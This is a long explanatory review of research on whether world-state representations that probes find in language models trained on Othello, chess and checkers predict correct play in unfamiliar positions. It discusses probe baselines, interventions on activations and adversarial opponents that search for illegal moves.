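# Do world-state representations found by probes predict robust behaviour in language models?

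## What is claimed when a world model is said to be found inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that learns to assign a probability to each possible next item in a sequence, given the items so far. When researchers say such a network has a world model, most mean that it has an internal record of the situation the sequence describes, such as the position on a chessboard after a list of moves. Nobody builds this record into the network, so if it exists, it formed during training.

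*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) calls the rival explanation "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process that generated the data. The difference matters mostly for unfamiliar inputs. A network that keeps track of the board should presumably continue to produce legal moves in positions it has never encountered, while one that relies on correlations should start to fail there. People therefore tend to take the discovery of a world model as a sign of reliability, but whether it is one depends on exactly what was found.

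"World model" has an older and more demanding meaning in reinforcement learning. *World Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as a model that predicts how an environment changes and how the change depends on an agent's actions. Work on language models usually uses a weaker definition. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that the network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and they leave the simulation of actions to later work. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term still lacks a precise definition. "World state" is the safer term for what researchers look for, which is the facts about the situation that an input describes, such as which piece is on which square.

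### Prediction, layers and activations

The items in a sequence are called tokens, which are word fragments in a chatbot and moves in a network that learns from games. During training, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and a program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This repeats over millions of sequences.

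The small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on the board game Othello has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start occupied). It has eight layers between input and output. For every position in the move list, each layer computes a vector of 512 numbers, called activations, using the previous layer's activations at that position and the ones before it. A last step turns the final 512 numbers into 60 scores, one per possible move. The training signal includes no explicit description of a board, two colours, or the rule that a player who encloses the opponent's discs flips them.

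### Why researchers use board games

It is hard to specify the true world state behind ordinary text, and harder still to check whether a network represents it. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed using chess instead, because its notation describes a simple, constrained and deterministic domain. A short program can replay any list of moves and return the exact position and every legal next move.

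The network gets much less. In the notation that many of these experiments use, the move d3c4 gives a starting square and a destination but not the piece, so the network can work out whether a bishop or a pawn has just moved only from the earlier moves. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, point out that chess has no sensor noise or hidden outside influences, so the main source of uncertainty about the position is whether the network has put the history together correctly. They describe the position with 75 labels, which cover the 64 squares, castling rights, whose turn it is, whether a pawn can capture en passant, and two move counters.

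### How a probe reads one square

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a world state from a network's activations. Take the Othello square E3. The researcher runs many partial games through the finished network and stores, for each, the 512 activations at one chosen layer after the last move. Next to each vector goes the true content of E3 at that moment (black, white or empty), which a replay program supplies. The researcher then fits

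$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the activation vector and $W$ a table of 3 × 512 weights. Each of the three answers gets a weighted sum of the activations as its score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Only $W$ changes during this fitting; the network itself stays frozen. Li, Hopkins and colleagues fitted their probes on 80% of the examples and measured errors on the other 20%.

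A probe of this form is a linear probe. Adding a small hidden layer makes it nonlinear, so it can detect combinations of activations that no weighted sum can express.

Probe scores usually give the percentage of individual squares classified correctly, which can make a network look better than it is. If a probe were right on 99% of squares and its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right only about 53% of the time (0.99^64). Real errors cluster, so the true figure will differ. Because of this gap between per-square and whole-board accuracy, Walker and Lyons, who train networks to output the chess position directly, count a state as correct only if all 75 labels are.

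A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. In the Othello data, a probe that ignores the activations and always answers "empty" is right 53% of the time, but linear probes on an untrained network with random weights were right on 71 to 73% of squares. Discs never leave the board, so whether a square is occupied depends only on whether that move has already appeared in the list, and random weights preserve much of the list. Colour is harder to recover. The untrained network is therefore the natural baseline, and a state counts as readable when a probe recovers it well above that baseline.

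*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a network's internal representation of a sentence holds exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. The same reasoning applies to games. The moves determine the board, so activations that preserve the moves also preserve the information about the board, and a powerful enough probe could work out the board from the moves by itself. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, an essay on the Othello work, raises this objection to nonlinear probes, because the probe might have worked out the board instead of the language model.

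The 2020 paper recommends using the best probe available, because in terms of information, probing for a property is no different from learning to compute it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg instead restrict the probe to simple functions. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover the same state directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none can recover it from the output. The restriction seems right for forecasting behaviour, because the move list always contains the information needed to work out the board, and the open question is how much of that computation the network has done by a given layer.

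### What an intervention adds

Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information the probe reads. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

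An intervention is a change made to the activations in the middle of a computation, to see whether the output changes as expected. In the Othello version, the probe first reports a board $B$. The researcher chooses a board $B'$ that differs in one square, say with a white disc turned black, and nudges the activations in small steps until the probe reports $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

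Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading $p(x)$ lies from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The network then finishes its computation from the altered activations. Flipping one disc changes which moves are legal, so if the network now favours the moves that are legal on $B'$, the record had a causal role.

Millière and Buckner list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories place on representation: the activations carry information about a feature, they influence behaviour in a task-relevant way, and they can misrepresent the feature. Ordinary probing provides evidence only for the first. Philosophers do not agree on the whole list, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition. But the condition that activations influence behaviour is hard to drop if the aim is to predict what a network will do.

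### Four claims in one phrase

"It has a world model" can assert any of the following.

1. Readable: a simple probe recovers the world state from the activations, well above the untrained baseline.
2. Used: the output depends on that state, so that an intervention on it changes the output as expected.
3. Coherent: the network continues alike after histories that lead to the same state, and differently after histories that lead to different states.
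4. Robust: the output stays correct when inputs leave the training distribution.

A toy world shows how one of these findings can hold without another. A robot starts in the first of five rooms in a row, facing the second, and has two moves, "step" and "turn". The only illegal move is stepping into an end wall. Several networks learn from lists of these moves, and each must name a legal next move.

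One network computes the robot's room and direction perfectly, and a linear probe can read both, but the network always outputs "turn". It doesn't use the state it computes, so intervening on the room number doesn't change its output. The network also never makes an illegal move on any input, so making only legal moves doesn't prove that a network has a world model either.

In a different network, the state is readable and used but not coherent. This network outputs "step" unless its record puts the robot against a wall, so changing the record from room 3 to room 5 switches the output to "turn". However, the record moves back one room whenever the robot turns twice in a row. "Step, step" and "step, turn, turn, step" both end in room 3, but the network continues from room 3 after the first and from room 2 after the second. If double turns are rare in the data, these errors barely lower the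 probe's average accuracy.

If we repair that fault but the record stops updating after 50 moves, the length of the longest training list, every pair of histories up to that length passes a test of coherence. The record misses move 51, so from move 52 on the robot can walk into walls. One could call this a failure of coherence too, and a network that allowed exactly the legal moves after every possible history could not fail at all. But actual tests only sample histories, and a sample drawn from familiar lengths doesn't show whether the network is robust on longer ones.

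Real networks can also pass some tests of a world model and fail others. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes. The networks' activations appeared to encode the taxi's location and their next turns were nearly always valid, but their route planning broke down under detours.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately define a world model without reference to behaviour. They note that a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. They also allow that a network may approximately satisfy their definition while relying on brittle rules of thumb for part of its output. On their account, then, finding a world model in a network does not show whether the network will behave robustly.

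### Unfamiliar inputs, illegal moves and weak moves

An out-of-distribution input differs from the training data in some specified way, and robustness to one kind of difference does not imply robustness to another. Walker and Lyons train on human games and test on games of random legal moves, which obey the same rules but lead to positions no human would reach. Random games also run longer, so Walker and Lyons add a test set of random games cut to human lengths to separate the two differences. For language tasks the change can look trivial. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether an item's price lies between two bounds, then replace the dollar sign with a lira sign.

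"Error" needs an equally careful definition, because a move can be illegal or it can be legal but bad. Only an illegal move is direct evidence that the model is tracking the board or applying the rules incorrectly, since a player who knows the board perfectly can still give away a queen.

Some training data blur the line between illegal moves and bad ones. Networks may learn from random games or from curated games, in which people or engines were trying to win (the Othello papers call these synthetic and championship games). In curated chess games, a bishop never jumps over a pawn and a strong player hardly ever gives away a queen for nothing, so both moves end up with low probability. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) point out in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that next-token training on such games does not let a network distinguish illegal moves from strategically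 bad ones. A network that gives a legal move low probability may therefore simply have learned that good players avoid it.

The usual measure is the legal-move rate, the share of predicted moves that the rules allow. Balogh and Jelasity use a stricter standard, soundness. $W(s)$ is the set of legal next moves after a move list $s$, and $m(s)$ is the network's chosen move. The network is sound if $m(s) \in W(s)$ for every legal list $s$ that has a legal next move. Test games can disprove soundness by turning up a single illegal prediction, but they can't prove it, however many are successful.

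### Three senses of "predict"

To say that a readable state predicts robust behaviour might mean that a high enough probe score guarantees that the network is sound, or at least that it stays correct under a stated change of input. This version is the easiest to test, because a single network that has an excellent probe score but makes illegal moves refutes it. Huang and colleagues describe a similar assumption as common, namely that a model will generalise on a task if and only if it has acquired a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task. However, that assumption concerns a whole mechanism, and a probe finds at most one part of it.

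A weaker reading is that a readable state raises the probability of correct behaviour. Individual counterexamples do not refute this claim; testing it requires comparing how often behaviour is correct with and without the readable state. Huang and colleagues tested a similar claim for individual inputs by trying to predict whether a model's answers would be right on five language tasks. They compared ordinary probes and confidence scores with methods built on features that interventions had shown to matter. Their best method transplants the key internal value from a new input into the model's computations on familiar inputs and checks whether the answer changes to match. Outside the training conditions, it beat the earlier methods by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, a score for how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. This suggests that evidence that a model uses a feature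 predicts correct answers better than evidence that the feature can be read. The result is little evidence on whether a network with a readable board state is more reliable than one without, because the study compares inputs to a model rather than different models and includes no board games.

In the remaining sense, probe accuracy predicts robust behaviour if it ranks models correctly. For example, if a probe recovers the board with 99% accuracy in one network and 90% in another, the first should make fewer illegal moves in strange positions. This would help someone choosing between two models, and it could hold even if neither network is sound. Testing it requires many networks that differ in known ways, such as the 24 chess models that Balogh and Jelasity trained by crossing six datasets with four training objectives. Even if the ranking is correct, more training games could have improved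 both the probe score and the legal-move rate, with neither responsible for the other. The ranking might then fail for two networks trained on the same amount of data.

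## How was the board found inside networks trained on Othello and chess?

Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board, and black moves first. On each turn, a player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs are enclosed in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All the enclosed discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the player with more discs wins.

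The move list shows directly which squares are occupied, but not who owns them. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and a disc may flip several times, so working out its colour requires replaying the game.

### Reading the board from an Othello network

Li and colleagues trained one copy of their eight-layer network on 20 million random games and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games from two online sources, keeping the rest for testing. On games outside the training data, the top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the copy trained on random games and 5.17% of the time for the copy trained on championship games. An untrained network chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time. Memorisation can't explain the 0.01% error rate, because the rate stayed almost as low when the training data left out one of the four possible openings.

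The two copies differ in both the kind and number of games, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the gap.

Li and colleagues then fitted linear probes to each layer, followed by nonlinear ones. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, curated games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, curated games | Nonlinear, random games |
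|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

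Linear probes did only a few points better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Nonlinear probes cut the error to 1.7% for random games and 9.4% for curated games, while on the untrained network they still got about 26% of squares wrong. This goes some way towards answering the worry that a nonlinear probe works out the board by itself. If it could do so from any activations that preserve the moves, it should have succeeded on the untrained network too. (Random weights might just make the moves harder to use, so the argument isn't conclusive.)

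Probes of moderate size were also less accurate on squares that had changed recently or had stayed the same for a very long time. Li and colleagues think the network takes a while to represent a change and later partly loses that information.

### Changing one disc during the computation

To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. Each test case consisted of a partial game, one square, and a change to that square, such as replacing a white disc on E6 with a black one. The procedure had four steps.

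1. The network processes the partial game as usual up to a chosen starting layer.
2. The researchers adjust the activation vector at the last move by gradient descent, with the update rule given earlier, so that the probe for that layer reports the altered board $B'$.
3. The network computes the next layer from the altered vector. The researchers repeat step 2 on the result, and so on up to the last layer.
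4. They compare the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves with the $N$ moves that are legal on $B'$. Every illegal move among the top $N$ counts as an error, and so does every legal move missing from them.

Repeating the edit matters because each layer also draws on the activations at earlier moves, which still fit the old board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and the change held only after further edits. Starting at layer 4 worked best, because earlier layers do not yet contain a reliable board and a later start leaves too few layers for the network to compute new moves from the edited board.

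On 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per case. The unedited network, scored against the same altered boards, averaged 2.68. The sets of predicted and legal moves are the same size, so each wrong move counts twice, once as an illegal move and once as a missing legal one. An average of 0.12 is thus about one wrong move in every 17 cases.

A second set contained 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach. On these, the network averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. It cannot have memorised the legal moves for these boards, since none of them appears in its training games. The later layers therefore seem to apply something like the rule of enclosure to whatever board the earlier layers provide. Of the experiment's results, this one most supports the idea that a readable board means robust play.

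But the test alters activations, and the input is still an ordinary partial game. It therefore doesn't show whether the earlier layers would work out the correct board from an unusual list of moves, which is what a network would face in use. Each "unreachable" board also differs in only one square from a board that occurs in normal play. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines running out from its square, so many of these lines may well have occurred in training.

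The same kind of edit can show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. Many other squares mattered in the network trained on curated games, which makes sense if it learned to predict strategic choices.

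### Why "mine" and "yours" worked better than "black" and "white"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a weighted sum can read the board if the squares are labelled differently, contrary to what this experiment had suggested. They took the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games and fitted linear probes that classify each square as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. These probes were right on 90.9% of squares at the first layer and 99.6% at the seventh. Linear probes for black, white and empty never did better than 75% on the same network.

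A little algebra shows how colour labels can hide a linear code. For some occupied square, let $s = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t = +1$ when it is black's turn and $-1$ when it is white's. The disc is black exactly when $s$ and $t$ have the same sign. Suppose the activations contain both numbers, each along its own direction. A linear probe for colour then needs weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that $as + bt + c$ is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two ways for a disc to be black require

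$$a + b + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + c > 0,$$

and adding these gives $c > 0$. The two ways for it to be white require

$$a - b + c < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b + c < 0,$$

which gives $c < 0$. No weights can satisfy both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can check whether the two signs agree, which is probably how the nonlinear probes recovered colour. Linear colour probes could still separate empty squares from occupied ones, and this accounts for much of their 75%.

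In hindsight, the relative code is natural for a network that predicts moves for both players, because the same rules apply to both. If every disc changes colour, black's legal moves become white's. The episode also shows that a poor probe score is weak evidence that a state is missing, because the researcher may have chosen labels that do not match the network's code.

It also makes the choice of baseline more important. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of 34 to 37% for an untrained network, which is a poor baseline because a probe that always answered "empty" would do better. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which rechecks the same trained network, uses a stricter baseline, the share of squares that a probe could get right by knowing only where discs were placed, without computing any flips. The reported figures imply that this share is roughly 80%. The linear colour probe scores below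 that, at 74.5%, so its small lead over an untrained network is not evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe that labels squares as mine, yours or empty reaches 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between the stricter baseline and a perfect score.

The linear code also allows a simpler intervention. Nanda and colleagues add a fixed vector to the activations at successive layers,

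$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\,p_d,$$

where $p_d$ is the direction the probe has learned for content $d$ (mine, yours or empty) on the chosen square, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Scored as in the earlier experiment, flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per case, against 0.12 with gradient descent and 2.72 with no intervention. They also erased discs, something that never happens in a real game, and this left 0.02 errors, against 0.11 and 2.73.

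These results are about as good as the earlier ones, but they are stronger evidence. Gradient descent through a nonlinear probe can change the activations in many ways, some of which might produce the desired moves for reasons unrelated to the board. Adding one fixed direction makes this much less likely. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) extends the method by building the board from pairs of vectors, one for the square and one for its content, so that an edit can swap a single pair and several edits can be added together.

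### How the network arrives at the board

Linear directions also let Nanda and colleagues trace part of the computation. Attention heads in these networks carry information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones. The heads in the first layer pass on which squares have already appeared as moves, and a probe applied immediately after them distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads draw only on the current player's earlier moves and others only on the opponent's, which fits the relative code.

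A linear probe can also detect which discs flip on the latest move. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, reaches 97% at the sixth layer. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. Measured against those moves, errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per case. This effect was weaker than that of editing the disc itself.

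In the account that grew out of this work, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its representation of the board and then derives the legal moves from it. The order is not always this clear, since late in the game Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board.

Much of the Othello evidence comes from a single network, which Li and colleagues trained on random games. Nanda and colleagues analyse it, as do *How High Is 0.6?* and *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of how to detect rule violations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) adds separate support because it used newly trained networks. In its eight-layer network, linear probes classified about 76% of squares correctly using colour labels and up to 99.5% using relative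 ones, almost the same as the earlier figures.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. Even a network with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and its board was about as readable as that of the eight-layer network at the same depth. To test whether a network used its board, they took two possible continuations of a game and replaced the network's board after one with its board after the other. They then compared its move scores with those it normally gave after the other continuation. The edit had much the same effect in a four-layer network as in the eight-layer one, but the one-layer networks did not use the board in this way. This is not very surprising, because the only step after their single layer converts activations into move scores, so no later layer can apply the rules to an edited board. Still, a linear probe found a board in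 a network that plays mostly legal moves without acting on that board.

In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect on the move, although probe accuracy was close to its peak there. A researcher who picks the layer with the best probe score may therefore be studying a representation that the network no longer uses.

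### From random Othello games to human chess games

The edits with measured success rates were all made to networks trained on random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) noted that the same techniques had given poor results on the Othello network trained on human games, and suspected that it had been trained on too few games. Karvonen therefore trained networks on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the larger collection of human Othello games.

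The input was the written record of a game, one character at a time, so the networks had to learn the notation as well as the rules. The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and the eight-layer network 99.6%. The larger network scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting. None of its 100 sampled games matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

A linear probe classified each square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour, 13 options in all. Karvonen fitted separate probes for white's turns and for black's, which avoids the problem with colour labels. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the 16-layer network and 99.1% in the eight-layer one, compared with about 75% for untrained networks. Empty squares inflate that 75% baseline. On untrained networks, the probes reached F1 scores of about 0.82 for empty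 squares but only 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces, whereas on trained networks every kind of piece scored at least 0.97. If errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would give a fully correct board only about 77% of the time.

To test whether the network uses its internal board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen identified the piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe direction from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The edited network then produced five moves, which a program checked for legality on the real board and on the board without the piece. The table shows the percentage of legal moves.

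| Network | Legal on the altered board | Legal on the original board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5 | 99.9 |
| 16 layers, with edit | 92.0 | 85.4 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0 | 99.8 |
| 8 layers, with edit | 90.4 | 81.8 |

Without the edit, most of the network's moves are illegal on the altered board because they use the missing piece. The edit mostly prevents this. The drop in legal moves on the original board is partly a sign that the edit worked, since a move through or onto the deleted piece's square is legal only if the piece is gone. For example, moving a queen to the square where the deleted pawn stood is legal on the altered board but illegal on the original.

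The 8% of moves that remain illegal on the altered board are harder to interpret. An intact network makes illegal moves far less often, so the edit either fails to remove the piece completely or damages something else. Karvonen shows one case of damage, in which deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. When Karvonen tried many edit strengths for each move and looked for one that produced legal moves, the rate of legal moves rose to about 98%. Because each strength was selected by its result, 98% is an upper limit on what this kind of edit can do.

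The results are not directly comparable with the Othello error counts. Every legal move is equally likely in random games, so if a network is trained on them, one can check its whole list of top moves against the rules. A network trained on human games would appear to fail this check even if its board were perfect, because it gives a low rank to legal moves that people avoid. Karvonen's test checks only the moves the network produces, which is fairer for a network trained on human games but less complete.

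The chess experiment shows that a network trained on enough human games, without random ones, can form a board representation that a probe can read and the network uses. It is not known whether 16 million human games would have done the same for Othello. The chess networks also learned to represent player skill, which random games cannot teach. A probe could tell weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. This representation of skill matters when such a network has to continue from a random position.

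### A readable board with hardly any legal play

A replication with checkers gave much less clear results. *CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) trained networks of one to eight layers on written records of either 22,607 human games or 16 million random ones. Linear probes then classified each of the 32 playable squares as mine, yours or empty. The best probe was right on 86.6% of squares for the eight-layer network trained on human games and 87.2% for the one trained on random games, compared with about 76% for untrained networks.

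The board was therefore about equally readable in the two networks, but one played legally for much longer. Joshi and colleagues had the networks generate games and counted the legal moves before the first invalid character. In 100 games, the network trained on human games produced 4,808 legal moves. The count for the network trained on random games stayed around 100, even at the end of training. If probe accuracy predicted how reliably a network follows the rules, the two counts should have been similar.

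The comparison covers only one pair of networks and has other weaknesses. A single wrong character ends the count, so a network might track the board well and still fail on notation. The network trained on human games may also have succeeded partly by memorising them. It trained for 600,000 steps of 100 samples each, or more than 2,600 passes over the data if each sample is one game. Joshi and colleagues report no check for copied games. The probe's score of 87% is also low compared with the Othello and chess results. If its errors were independent, it would get about one whole board in a hundred right.

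Joshi and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations, so their experiment does not show whether either network used the board that the probes partly recovered.

### Seven language models on the same games

The Othello and chess networks were small and built for one game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello training with seven general language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the largest with about seven billion parameters. They used the games Li and colleagues had collected, and tested each model with and without earlier training on text. After training on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. After training on the curated games, the error rate ranged from 3.3% to 13.7%. Earlier training on text often made the results worse, particularly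 when the models had few games to learn from.

What they probed was not the board. Yuan and Søgaard object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how a model arranges its information as a whole, so they compared the models with one another. They gave two models the same partial games, collected the final-layer activations $F_1$ and $F_2$, and looked for a linear map that turns one set into the other:

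$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert.$$

Yuan and Søgaard then measured the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the real ones, where 100% means the vectors point in the same direction. One version of the fitting procedure used information about which activations came from the same partial game, and another matched the two sets without it. Across the pairs of models, the similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. They also compared the vectors for individual squares and found examples in which the vector most similar to that of the top predicted move belonged to a neighbouring square.

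They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model of Othello than the earlier probing results. That seems too generous, because two models can resemble each other if both record which squares have already appeared or how long the game has lasted, and a model can record either without working out which discs have been flipped. Similarity figures for untrained models would have helped to rule this out, but they report none. The results for neighbouring squares suggest that the models learned the layout of the board, but the layout is the same in every game and doesn't determine what is on a square at a given moment.

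Another problem is that the similarity figures come from models trained on only 20,000 games. Models with that little training chose an illegal next move 24 to 38% of the time on random games, so what they had in common was not enough for reliable play even on familiar kinds of games.

The study did not test behaviour on unfamiliar positions. Its test games came from the same two collections as the training games, and it included no interventions. In the most demanding test, each model had to produce two consecutive moves, and the error of models trained on the full set of random games rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard connect this rise with the difficulty of planning ahead, but it needs another explanation because a legal move requires no planning. After one legal move, the model faces another ordinary position from a random game, where it should do about as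 well as before.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests networks trained on Othello on unfamiliar tasks. It fine-tunes them on small sets of randomly generated outputs and checks whether they generalise to new games based on the board position. The networks had produced legal moves nearly 100% of the time, but their generalisation to the new tasks did not follow the board position.

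## Do networks with a readable board play correctly in unfamiliar positions?

Most of the legal-move rates reported so far come from games of the same kind as the training games. An early exception is Li and colleagues' work on Othello. Black can open on C5, D6, E3 or F4, and they trained a new network on 20 million random games that never open on C5, which excludes a quarter of all possible games. This network chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original.

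This is good evidence against memorisation but weak evidence about unfamiliar positions, because different move orders can lead to the same board, as Li and colleagues concede in a footnote. For example, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce the same seven-disc position, with white to move. The training set excludes every game that opens with C5 but includes games that open with D6, so the network can learn about all the later positions from those. C5 can also still appear as a later move. The test games are random and of normal length, like the training games, and the main novelty is C5 as the first move.

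### Opponents that look for illegal moves

Ordinary test games may contain few of the positions in which a network is weakest. In February 2026, Balogh and Jelasity published a way to search for such positions. An opponent plays chess against the network and tries to steer it into making an illegal move. A single illegal move shows that the network is not sound. They test only for soundness because it can be learned, at least in theory, whereas no method can learn from examples alone to allow every legal continuation and nothing else, even for fairly simple formal languages.

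The 24 networks have the same design, with 12 layers and 86 million weights. Three of the six datasets contain random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain curated games: 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million in which Stockfish played white against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No training game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

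Balogh and Jelasity trained a network on each dataset with each of four objectives. The usual one, here called the next-move objective, rewards the network for predicting the next move played in the game. The all-moves objective trains the network to spread probability evenly over every square that holds a movable piece, and then over every square the chosen piece can reach. This teaches the rules more directly, and it doesn't penalise a legal move just because good players avoid it. The other two objectives each combine one of these with a linear board probe that learns together with the network, so that training also makes the board more readable.

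In each test game, the network plays black and always makes its top-ranked move, while the opponent plays white and makes only legal moves. Most pairings would then produce the same game every time, so Balogh and Jelasity start from 1,000 different ten-move openings taken from the network's training games. The network fails if it makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

The strongest of the five opponents looks one move ahead. Let $s$ be the moves so far, $M(b \mid sa)$ the probability the network gives to reply $b$ if white plays $a$, and $W(sa)$ the set of replies that are legal at that point. For each of its own legal moves $a$, the opponent computes

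$$f(s,a) = \max_{b \,\notin\, W(sa)} M(b \mid sa),$$

the probability of the likeliest illegal reply. It then plays the move with the highest $f$. Balogh and Jelasity call this opponent the Illegal Move Oracle.

The other four choose their moves more simply:

- a random legal move;
- the legal move that the network itself considers most probable, which lets the network play both sides but corrects its errors as white;
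- the legal move that the network considers least probable, an idea from the detour experiments of Vafa and colleagues;
- the legal move after which a probe makes the largest error in reading the board.

The table gives the percentage of legal moves on ordinary test games, followed by the percentage of games in which the network failed. The "illegal-reply" columns use a variant of the strongest opponent that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of taking the highest.

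| Training games | Next-move objective: legal moves | Fails against random | Fails against illegal-reply | All-moves objective: legal moves | Fails against random | Fails against illegal-reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34 | 95.4 | 100 | 95.39 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.14 | 85.4 | 99.9 | 98.62 | 93.1 | 99.9 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86 | 67.3 | 99.4 | 99.85 | 87.4 | 96.7 |
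| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.40 | 82.3 | 100 | 96.71 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77 | 14.9 | 64.4 | 99.91 | 91.3 | 98.5 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85 | 10.7 | 48.1 | 99.98 | 91.4 | 95.1 |

None of the networks is sound. Those trained on the three largest datasets, including the versions with a joint probe, make legal moves 99.75 to 99.98% of the time on test games, about as often as Karvonen's chess networks. But most of them fail in nearly every game against an opponent that looks for moves they will answer illegally.

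A high probe score doesn't guarantee that a network is sound. In the networks trained on the largest datasets without a joint probe, Balogh and Jelasity's linear probes correctly read 94 to 97% of squares, well above the roughly 75% that Karvonen found for untrained chess networks. Training the network and probe jointly raised this to almost 100%. However, with 10 million random games and the next-move objective, the jointly trained network still failed in 97.6% of games against the Illegal Move Oracle, compared with 97.2% without the joint probe.

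### How many failures would ordinary errors produce?

A network that almost always makes legal moves can still make an illegal one in many games, because each game has many moves. If errors are independent, a network that is right 99.98% of the time plays 75 moves without an illegal one in $0.9998^{75}$, or 98.5%, of games. At 99.75%, the figure is 83%. Ordinary errors should therefore produce an illegal move in between 1.5% and 17% of games of that length, and in fewer when the network plays only one side.

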